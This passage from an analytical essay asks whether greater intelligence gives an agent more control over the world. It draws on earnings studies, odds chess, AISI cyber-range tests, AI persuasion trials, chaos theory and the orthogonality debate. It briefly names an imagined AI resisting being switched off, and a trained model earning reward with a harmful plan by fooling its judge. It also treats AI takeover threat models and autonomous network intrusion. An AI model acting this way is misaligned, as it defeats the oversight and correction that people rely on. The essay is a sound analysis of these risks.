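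The link may weaken among the most successful people. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory test for military service. Average cognitive ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Occupational prestige showed a similar but less pronounced plateau. Linköping University (2023), announcing the study, said that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive abilities. The researchers explain the plateau by arguing that luck and social background matter more at the top. The University of Amsterdam (2023) noted that the study covered only Swedish men and measured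 only cognitive skills.

Another paper, *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, disputes the plateau. It finds that the relationship gets steeper near the top, whether one looks at the average earnings of people with a given ability or the average ability of people with given earnings. The reach premise depends on the first measure, but Keuschnigg and colleagues used the second. If a few people of ordinary ability have spectacular luck, they will fill the top income bracket and pull down its average ability score, even if greater ability raises everyone's expected earnings. So the Swedish plateau, even if it is real, doesn't show that additional ability stops raising expected earnings.

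All of these studies also cover a narrow range of ability, which limits what they can say about a much wider gap. A correlation depends on how much people differ as well as on how much each difference matters. In the simplest model,

$$r = \frac{b\sigma}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma^2 + s^2}},$$

where $r$ is the correlation, $b$ is the income that one extra unit of intelligence brings, $\sigma$ is the spread of intelligence in the group, and $s$ is the spread in income due to everything else, including luck. Measure both intelligence and income in human standard deviations, so that $\sigma = 1$. A correlation of 0.23 then gives $b = 0.23$ and $s \approx 0.97$. Now imagine a population in which intelligence varies ten times as much, with $b$ and $s$ unchanged. The correlation becomes $2.3/\sqrt{2.3^2 + 0.97^2}$, or about 0.92. Intelligence would go from a minor influence on income to the main one, although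 each unit of it brings exactly as much as before.

A weak correlation among people is therefore compatible with a very strong effect between people and something far more intelligent. But the calculation assumes that $b$ stays the same far outside the measured range. It could fall as other factors become bottlenecks, or rise if some strategies only become possible above a certain level of ability. We can't tell which from the human data, so they give the reach premise modest support over small gaps in intelligence and very little over large ones.

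### Chess with a piece missing

Chess provides a wider gap in skill and a precise way to measure its value. A stronger player can give "odds" by starting the game with a piece missing, and the size of the handicap that makes a match even shows how large a disadvantage in resources the extra skill can offset. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program far stronger than any human player, has versions that specialise in odds games, which had played more than a million such games by December 2025.

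Four of Leela Chess Zero's own reports describe results against strong players. *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) covers an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, and *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) covers an earlier one against Awonder Liang. The rook results come from *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the last contest, in which the program gave up its queen and its opponents gave up only a knight. The times are minutes per player for the whole game, plus seconds added after each move.

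| Leela's handicap | Time | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 min + 10 s | Lenderman | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Liang | 6 wins, 4 draws, no losses |
| Knight | Other games in the same match | Liang | No wins, 3 draws, 1 loss |
| Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
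| Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players | Lost 14–20 |

Liang's match against Leela began at a time control of 10 minutes plus 5 seconds, according to lkaufman's forum announcement, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024). Xiong was the only player to beat Leela overall in the queen-for-knight contest. At least eight other masters and grandmasters tried at the same speed, and most scored well under 30%.

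The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these versions of Leela, uses such games to estimate the rating a human would need to be evenly matched with it in a slow game. His estimates are about 2600 when Leela is missing a knight and 2400 when it is missing a rook. A typical international master is rated about 2400, and the best players in the world are above 2700. Kaufman values a knight at about three pawns at the start of a game and a rook at about four, so at this level an extra pawn's worth of material makes up for about 200 rating points of human skill.

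Time is also a resource, and in these games it mattered more than the difference between a knight and a rook. With a rook missing, Leela performed at a rating of about 2900 in fast games and about 2300 in slow ones. The project's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra thinking time helps the weaker player much more than the stronger one. Leela catches up by keeping the position complicated until its opponent makes a mistake, and people make fewer mistakes when they have more time. In Jerusalem, nobody who started a rook ahead beat it with an accuracy score below 97%, and some lost with scores above 90%.

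The Jerusalem figures probably understate what the program can do, because it played at blitz speed, handled up to twelve games at once on one graphics card, and faced many young players whose ratings may have lagged behind their strength. But being very good at ordinary chess was not enough to get these results. Its developers also trained a network specially for playing from behind, which the Leela team credits with a tremendous improvement at knight odds.

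Skill can therefore replace a surprising amount of material, but chess is a favourable case. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can work out the consequences of a move without playing it. It can also easily practise millions of times. Its opponent can't call for help, change the rules or switch the program off. An agent in an economy would have none of these advantages by default. Even in chess, skill can't make up for every shortage of material. Xiong won from a large enough lead, and a program left with only a king could not win at all.

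### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Tests of AI models come closer to the ideal experiment, because an examiner can give several models the same task and the same starting access. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with simulated company networks, where a model starts with limited access and has to extend it until it controls the network. How far it gets depends on whether skill can turn a little access into a lot, a question that definitions of intelligence leave open.

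In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported results for "The Last Ones", a simulated attack with 32 steps, from first exploring a network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. With the same limit of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and the company's newer Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

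The network and the budget were the same for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so better access can't explain the difference between them. Greater general intelligence may not explain it either, since a developer can also improve a model's security skills specifically. Models also got further with more tokens, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond the budget it had.

The April network was an easy target because it had known weaknesses, no one was defending it, and models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI said it therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

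AISI has since built harder simulations. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with about 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. On this task the newer model gained the same control with fewer resources, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by intelligence.

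The result has important limits. AISI turned off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. The network was small and unusually designed, and it had automated protection but no human or AI security team to respond to an intrusion. A setup error also placed the models further inside the network than AISI intended. This makes the successes less impressive, though if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error can't explain why it failed where the others succeeded.

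The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI regards the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models behaved in ways it had not seen before. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber-defence agency, is more cautious. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, because many organisations protect them poorly.

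### Persuasion

People control many of the resources that others depend on, so an agent without direct access to those resources could still gain influence by persuading the people who control them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested several leading AI models against human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

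The AI models moved opinions further than every group of people they faced. They beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. They also beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the first two experiments, no individual person's estimated effect was higher than the AI average.

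In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with an AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence relative to the control group. Talking with a canvasser, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased it by about 7 pence.

These results are good evidence that AI can gain influence through conversation, but weaker evidence that intelligence is the reason. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write replies of 54 words on average, whereas the AI models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI models write at human speed and length, the models' lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims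 from inaccurate ones.

So the AI models won mainly by giving people more information, rather than by finding an argument the debaters had missed. Part of this advantage resembles access, since nobody can type 294 words in a second, but the models also needed skill to choose relevant claims that fast. The experiment restricted speed and length together, so it can't separate access from skill. The distinction may matter little to someone worried about AI influence, because developers have no obvious reason to slow their systems to human speed.

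More importantly, the effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked with strangers, typically for 10 to 14 minutes, with little at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuasive AI may be unable to reach its intended audience, and may not outperform persuaders whom that audience already knows and trusts.

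## What limits the control that intelligence can bring?

Skill brings quick results in chess and simulated network attacks because the effect of an action soon becomes clear. Much of the world is harder to control, because some events are impossible to predict, some facts can be learned only through slow experiments, and even an excellent plan achieves nothing without the means to carry it out. Each of these limits supports an objection to the reach premise and would apply even if nobody resisted the agent.

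### Chaos and prediction

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially, so two nearly identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict, because nobody can measure a starting point perfectly.

A companion post by Heninger (2023), *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates the ceiling for a simplified pinball table. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius $R$ of 2 cm and separated by gaps $L$ of 5 cm. Imagine two balls approaching a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance $d_0$ apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles, and the bounce doubles the difference. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them is

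$$d_1 \ge \frac{2L}{R}\, d_0 = 5\, d_0.$$

The gap between the two balls grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom ($10^{-10}$ metres), after 12 bounces it is about 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. One ball could then hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it completely. Fixing a ball's position more precisely wouldn't solve this, because quantum mechanics would then make its velocity less certain.

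Better instruments help, but with steeply diminishing returns. A camera accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre would let a player predict about six bounces. To predict twelve, the player would need a camera ten thousand times more accurate.

The weather is the best-known chaotic system, and Heninger and Johnson say that detailed forecasts more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than a guess from historical averages. They also suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate someone precisely over a long period. They accept that averages are sometimes predictable when individual events are not, though in some chaotic systems the averages also shift unpredictably.

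It is hard to tell where the limits of prediction lie. Meteorologists have long put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, searched for starting conditions that would make GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, reproduce the weather of 2020. With the conditions they found, GraphCast's error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and its forecasts kept some skill for at least 33 days.

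Vonich and Hakim showed that starting conditions exist from which a model can follow the weather for a month, but not that anyone could identify them in advance. Their search used the weather that came later, so nobody could have made those forecasts at the time. Part of the improvement also came from compensating for GraphCast's own errors. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different model, its error fell by 21% at best.

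### Steering what nobody can predict

An agent can sometimes control something without predicting it far ahead. Heninger describes how professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball with the flippers, then aiming for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. A commenter on the forum copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* replied that control usually works this way, since only a fool gets into avoidable situations that demand genius. People deal with the weather similarly, by building roofs and drains that work whatever the weather is next month.

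Frequent correction can also stop errors from building up. Suppose a pinball player could measure the ball's path to within a thousandth of a millimetre after every bounce and nudge the ball back on course. The error would grow roughly fivefold before the next nudge reduced it, so the player could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely. Because the player chose the path, they would also know where the ball would be after a hundred bounces.

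Small pushes can have large effects in a chaotic system, which can help an agent that is able to act on it. One reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, the forum copy of Heninger and Johnson's post, called chaotic systems "steerable systems" for this reason. Another agreed, but only for an agent that can keep intervening, because the system soon drifts from the chosen path if the agent loses contact.

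Researchers have begun to test this idea in simulations. In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) used small pushes to prevent extreme events in a simple chaotic system that their controller could observe only partially and imperfectly. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) tried something similar on a simulated tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, their program made an imperfect one-hour forecast and worked out where removing water vapour near the sea surface would weaken the storm most.

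The storm weakened in five of the six versions they tried, all except the one that confined the program to the smallest areas. The program needed to act on less than about 1,000 square kilometres at a time, compared with around 100,000 in an earlier study of cooling the ocean.

This was still a very favourable test, because the program used the same weather model that generated the storm and received accurate measurements from every second point on the model's grid. Sawada and colleagues do not claim that anyone could do this to a real cyclone. To do so, someone would have to cut evaporation by 25–50% over hundreds of square kilometres of open sea, then move the operation as the best location changed. Skill can reduce the physical effort that control takes, but an agent still needs a way to exert it.

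Another reply, made in the forum post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, is that the argument from chaos would imply that humans can't achieve much either, yet they have found many regularities to exploit. They can also create new ones. For example, a double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from the end of another, normally swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. The post concludes that chaos would protect people only if they had already found nearly all the useful regularities, and that there is no good reason to believe they have. But this doesn't show that many regularities remain to be found, and the number probably differs a great deal between fields.

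A limit that applies to every intelligence may be far above human ability. Another commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* imagined an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually clever people working together at a hundred times human speed. It couldn't forecast next year's weather, but it could do many things that humanity can't. Chaos mainly rules out plans that depend on a long chain of exact events and can't be corrected along the way.

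### Does long-range strategy reward intelligence?

Companies and countries are hard to predict for similar reasons, since large numbers of people react to one another over many years. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that superior intelligence would therefore bring little advantage in long-range strategy.

Some researchers distinguish work that can be judged when it is delivered, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, from strategies that can only be judged years later. They think forecasting errors grow the further ahead one looks, until the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb and more skill doesn't help. They expect an AI engineer to be far better than a human one, but an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage over a human executive, if any. A chess program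 can sacrifice its queen because it can work through the possible replies, but a company's rivals and customers can respond in too many ways for that.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on the army's cognitive test. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored higher, about 1.2 above average, but earned a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information well were the key to leadership, top executives would come from the highest 0.1% of scorers.

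This evidence has the same weakness as the Swedish study of top earners, because the average score of people in a job doesn't measure how much ability helps them do it. Boards also look for experience, contacts and ambition, and few people have all of these as well as a score in the top 0.1%. In the same data, executives' scores rise with the size of the company, from about 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest. Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay their chief executives so much that they would presumably hire cleverer ones if it were worthwhile. That is a reasonable point about the human range, but we can infer little from it about an agent far outside that range.

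Readers of the essay raised two further objections. One disputed how it sorts occupations, since mathematicians may pursue a programme for decades, whereas many companies concentrate on the next quarter and many politicians on the next election. Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined an approach to the Poincaré conjecture that Grigori Perelman later turned into a proof. The other reader pointed out that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, so a sceptic would have to rule out all of them. This is a fair criticism of the essay's confident title, but it doesn't establish the reach premise, because anyone who asserts that premise has to give some reason to think such a strategy exists.

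A more basic reply is that long-run success doesn't require a long-range plan. If better short-range decisions made one company's funds grow 1% more each week than a rival's, it would have 68% more money after a year, even if nobody had looked more than a week ahead. An agent that can't foresee the future can also acquire things useful in most futures, such as money and permissions, which would raise its empowerment. Barak and Edelman's argument works better against elaborate schemes than against a long series of good decisions. They accept that AI will be very good at short-range work, but expect people to use such systems too.

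They also gave a reason to doubt that developers could train long-range skill at all. A system that learns by trial and error has to succeed sometimes to learn what success requires. If every step carries a 5% risk of a dead end, it gets through 100 steps only about 0.6% of the time. Developers have made progress on this since 2022, and the newest model's successful runs in AISI's hardest network test typically took about 15 hours. But that is still far shorter than a strategy that takes years to pay off.

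### The competence circuit

It may take a long time to discover the rules of even a predictable world. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, uses this idea to dispute the claim that a superintelligence could gain decisive technology within days or weeks. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), he argues that someone still has to test even clever hypotheses.

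His "competence circuit" divides an agent's effect on the world into three parts:

$$\text{competence} = IKC + KC + C.$$

$I$ is intelligence, which he defines narrowly as skill at choosing which hypotheses to test, given the same knowledge and computing budget. $K$ is the relevant knowledge the agent already has. $C$ is access, which he calls control. All three range from 0 to 1. The first term represents new discoveries, the second the use of known procedures, and the third what an agent can do through access alone.

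The product $IKC$ is zero if any of its factors is zero. Luuk illustrates the role of knowledge with Archimedes, who was brilliant but could not have developed the theory of relativity because he lacked the mathematics and observations it depended on. He illustrates the role of access with rulers of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state and did enormous harm with little understanding of economics or public health.

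The formula gives access more weight than intelligence because of how Luuk chose to combine the terms, so it can't show that access matters more. Rewritten as $C(1 + K + IK)$, it implies that doubling access always doubles competence, whereas raising intelligence from its minimum to its maximum increases competence by at most half. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device rather than a quantitative law. The formula also leaves out that an agent may use its access to gain more access, as the models did in AISI's simulated networks.

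### How much faster would a cleverer agent discover things?

Luuk puts a number on intelligence with a simple model of research. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a share $r$ are productive, meaning that testing them would lead to progress. With probability $b$, which represents its intelligence, the agent identifies the best one. Otherwise, with probability $1-b$, it picks at random and finds a productive one with probability $r$. Its total chance of a productive pick is therefore

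$$p(b) = b + (1-b)\,r.$$

On average, an agent needs $1/p(b)$ tests to make progress. If every test takes the same time, the speed-up from greater intelligence is the ratio of the two agents' chances:

$$M = \frac{b_{\text{high}} + (1-b_{\text{high}})\,r}{b_{\text{low}} + (1-b_{\text{low}})\,r}.$$

Luuk gives his "regular" agent an intelligence of 0.1 and his "superintelligent" one 0.9. The speed-up then depends on how rare productive hypotheses are.

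| Share of productive hypotheses ($r$) | Chance of a productive pick, $b = 0.9$ | Chance of a productive pick, $b = 0.1$ | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | None |
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 91% | 19% | 4.8 times |
| 1% | 90.1% | 10.9% | 8.3 times |
| Close to 0 | About 90% | About 10% | Just under 9 times |

When most hypotheses are productive, random guessing works well and intelligence adds little. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the speed-up from intelligence approaches $0.9/0.1 = 9$ but never exceeds it, however hard the problem is.

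Luuk then simulated a longer search, in which some discoveries had to come before others. He ran six scenarios 100 times each, varying how much the agents knew at the start, how many useless hypotheses they faced and how long a test took. The superintelligent agent finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as the regular one. Even an "oracle" with $b = 1$, which always chose the best hypothesis available, needed 902 units of time on average when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one. (The slow scenario also had more complicated interactions between discoveries, so test time may not explain the whole difference.)

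However, slow tests did not reduce the superintelligent agent's relative lead. In the slow scenario, it finished in 979 units, while the regular agent took 8,753. In the fast scenario, they took 10.5 and 90.3. So if an AI and its human rivals both have to wait for experiments, the AI can still get well ahead, though slow experiments give people more time to notice.

Mandatory approvals also reduced the superintelligent agent's relative lead. In the fast scenario, Luuk added ten points at which an agent had to wait for authorisation. This raised the superintelligent agent's time from 10.5 to 51.5 units and the regular agent's from 90.3 to 146. The speed-up fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 because both agents faced the same kind of waits and the superintelligent one had wasted little time before.

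### What the ceiling depends on

The ceiling of nine exists because $b$ can't exceed 1, so no agent can be more than ten times as fast as one with an intelligence of 0.1. It is not a prediction about real AI systems. If the regular agent had an intelligence of 0.009, the ceiling would be 100. Luuk tried that too, and found speed-ups of up to 55 times. Nobody has measured where human researchers fall on this scale, so we can't use the formula to work out how much faster than people a superintelligence could be.

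The other crucial assumption in Luuk's model is that every test takes a fixed amount of time, whoever runs it. An intelligent agent might design a quicker experiment, or one that answers several questions together. Suppose a machine has ten new parts and each prototype takes 100 days to build and test. An engineer who is right about each part 99% of the time can put all ten into one prototype, and it will work about 90% of the time. For an engineer who is right half the time, only about one such prototype in a thousand would work, so they would have to test the parts separately. In this example, better prediction reduces the number of tests that must be run in sequence. Luuk's model doesn't allow for this because it requires a separate test for each discovery.

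Luuk answers that a new experimental method is itself a hypothesis, so somebody has to test it at the old speed first. Running many experiments in parallel takes equipment and permission, and it doesn't help when each experiment depends on the last. But he concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster, and that his simulation leaves this out.

Luuk also acknowledges that the model omits discovery by reasoning alone. Bostrom has argued that a superintelligence might infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk's counterexample is the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but detected only in 2012. He accepts that mathematics needs no experiments, but adds that a theorem gives no one control over the physical world until someone uses it to build something. The Higgs example shows that confirmation can be slow, but an agent doesn't always need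 confirmation before it acts. If it is confident enough and can tolerate failure, it can test its plan by carrying it out.

Some dangerous plans may need no new discoveries, and the main obstacle to those plans is access. In the scenario where agents began with most of the knowledge and faced no useless hypotheses, the superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast as the regular one, because both finished quickly.

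### Digital and physical work

Luuk makes an exception for purely digital domains. An agent looking for a flaw in software can try an attack, see the result within seconds and try again, perhaps in thousands of copies at once. AISI's simulated networks offered such conditions. If the agent can also achieve its goal digitally, for example by transferring money or reconfiguring servers, the slowness of physical experiments and physical distance offer no protection. He therefore recommends restricting what AI systems can do and know, and requiring independent approval for critical actions.

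An agent that can act only digitally can still get physical work done by paying people to do it. The furniture maker's purchasing system sends only emails and payments, and suppliers deliver timber by lorry in return. A digital agent with funds could commission laboratory work or construction in the same way, but it would have to wait for deliveries and results, so this work would proceed more slowly than its digital work.

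Digital work can have slow stages as well. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Besides writing the code, someone has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it.

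A simple calculation shows how such a gap can arise. If writing code takes a share $s$ of a project's time and becomes 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%), while everything else stays the same, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/2.8}.$$

With $s$ at about 36%, the factor is 1.3, which matches the 30% rise in releases. Even instantaneous coding would then speed the project up by only about 56%. The real figures may not match this closely, since 180% was the largest increase the researchers found. The calculation also assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If AI took over checking and planning too, the limit would rise, so the finding is better evidence about AI that assists with one stage than about an agent that does the whole job.

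There is less evidence from laboratories. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which access to AI models gave novices no statistically significant benefit in laboratory work. That doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and the models dated from mid-2025, so later ones might help more. The trial also tested AI only as an adviser to novices, who carried out the procedures themselves. A system that could direct experienced technicians or laboratory robots wouldn't be limited by a novice's skill, but cells would still take time to grow.

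## Would a more intelligent agent come to share human values?

Slow experiments and missing permissions limit what an agent can do without changing its goals. According to the mismatch premise, greater intelligence wouldn't correct those goals either. Many people expect that it would, reasoning that an AI clever enough to outwit humanity would also see that filling the world with paperclips is pointless. If a very intelligent agent did come to want what people want, its control would be much less of a threat.

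### Three readings of the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom explains the orthogonality thesis by picturing intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, where almost every point represents a possible agent. He allows for a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, or an agent that badly wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

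Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning and therefore very effective at getting what he wants.

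People read the thesis in at least three ways. The weakest reading is that such combinations are possible, and a footnote in Bostrom's paper makes clear that he means only this. A stronger reading is that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, so that a highly intelligent agent is about as likely to have one goal as another. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes these two claims and criticises a well-known defence of the thesis for sounding like the stronger one. The third reading is that the methods people use to train AI will, at least sometimes, produce capable agents with bad goals.

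The argument depends on the engineering claim. The mere possibility of an intelligent agent with bad goals is not enough, since it is also possible to build an airliner that dives without warning, and people still fly. A lack of correlation between intelligence and good goals wouldn't show that bad goals are likely either, because developers try to instil good goals rather than picking them at random. Conversely, even if more intelligent agents tended to have better goals, a failure rate of one in ten would be alarming. The danger depends on how often training goes wrong, and the thesis includes no estimate of that.

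Bostrom added that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This argument was more persuasive when people expected programmers to write an AI's goals by hand. Developers now train models on human writing and feedback, which contain much information about what people value.

### Why predictions converge and goals need not

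In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why more intelligence wouldn't be enough to correct an agent's goals. They start with how to score a prediction. Suppose an AI has to estimate the chance that tomorrow will be dry, and the best estimate is 80%. If its reward is the probability it gave to the actual outcome, answering "80%" gets an average reward of $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. Answering "100%" gets an average of 0.8, so the AI learns to exaggerate.

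Rewarding the logarithm of the probability solves this problem. The average score for an answer of $p$ is then

$$0.8 \ln p + 0.2 \ln(1-p),$$

which is highest at exactly $p = 0.8$. It is about −0.50 there, −0.54 at 90% and minus infinity at 100%. Developers use this kind of score to train language models to predict text. An AI can raise its average score only by making its probabilities more accurate. Because there is only one reality to check them against, good predictors with the same information end up making similar predictions.

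Goals have no equivalent check. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were choosing the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\, u(o).$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $u(o)$, the outcome's utility, is how much the agent values it. The theorem allows $u$ to be almost anything. Observations can show that $P$ is wrong, but they can't show that $u$ is false.

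Suppose the furniture maker tries out two purchasing systems, one that pursues a low price per part and one that pursues the firm's profit. A supplier offers forty years' worth of screws at a third of the usual price. Both systems correctly predict that the order would fill the warehouse and empty the bank account. The first places the order and the second declines. Better forecasts wouldn't bring the two systems closer to the same decision, because they already agree about the facts.

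This asymmetry shows that better prediction doesn't by itself pull an agent's goals toward human values. Other parts of training might, since developers also reward models for behaviour that people approve of. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there should be ways to give an AI good goals, but they object that nobody has a simple way to score how far it is trying to do what people want without the AI being able to game the score. A forecast of dry weather is wrong if it rains, whether or not the trainer understands meteorology, but a harmful plan can still earn a reward if it fools the person judging it.

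### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for existential risk from AI is invalid because its two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think this is true of general intelligence, which is human intelligence greatly enlarged. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think this is true only of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has been given.

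Müller and Cannon argue that an AI could escape control only if it could reconsider its situation broadly, and that an agent able to do this should also be able to reconsider its goals, as people do. A chess program, for example, considers only the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to realise that its power supply and its opponent's state of mind also affect whether it wins. Müller and Cannon compare this ability with that of a general, who must keep working out what the problem is, while a foot soldier only looks for ways to carry out orders.

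Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. People who fear such a program assume that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the program could consider both thoughts. He argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence, because looking beyond the board is itself a way to win. An agent that considers changing its goal needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the standard it has is its current goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead will judge each option by how many paperclips it leads to, so it will normally keep the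 goal it has.

Häggström allows for exceptions. In one of his examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

He also explains why the Go program might never believe that some things are more important than winning. If "important" means "leads to more wins", that claim is false, and intelligence helps an agent reject false claims. Similarly, an intelligent agent can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese without believing it.

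This answers the charge that the argument is invalid, since both premises can use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense. But Häggström assumes that the agent has one stable final goal that governs all its reflection, and he admits that this makes part of his reasoning circular. People seem to have many conflicting desires, and thinking about them can change which ones prevail. An AI trained on human writing may resemble people in this respect, so reflection could change its goals. Reflection might not improve them, though, since highly intelligent people who reflect at length still reach very different conclusions about how to live.

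### Would knowing what is right be enough?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral truths much as it discovers physical ones, then act on them. Häggström points out that this also assumes that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truth, and that learning it would compel the agent to act accordingly. He doubts that moral realism and both assumptions are all true, but concedes that if they are, his paperclip maximiser would probably abandon its goal.

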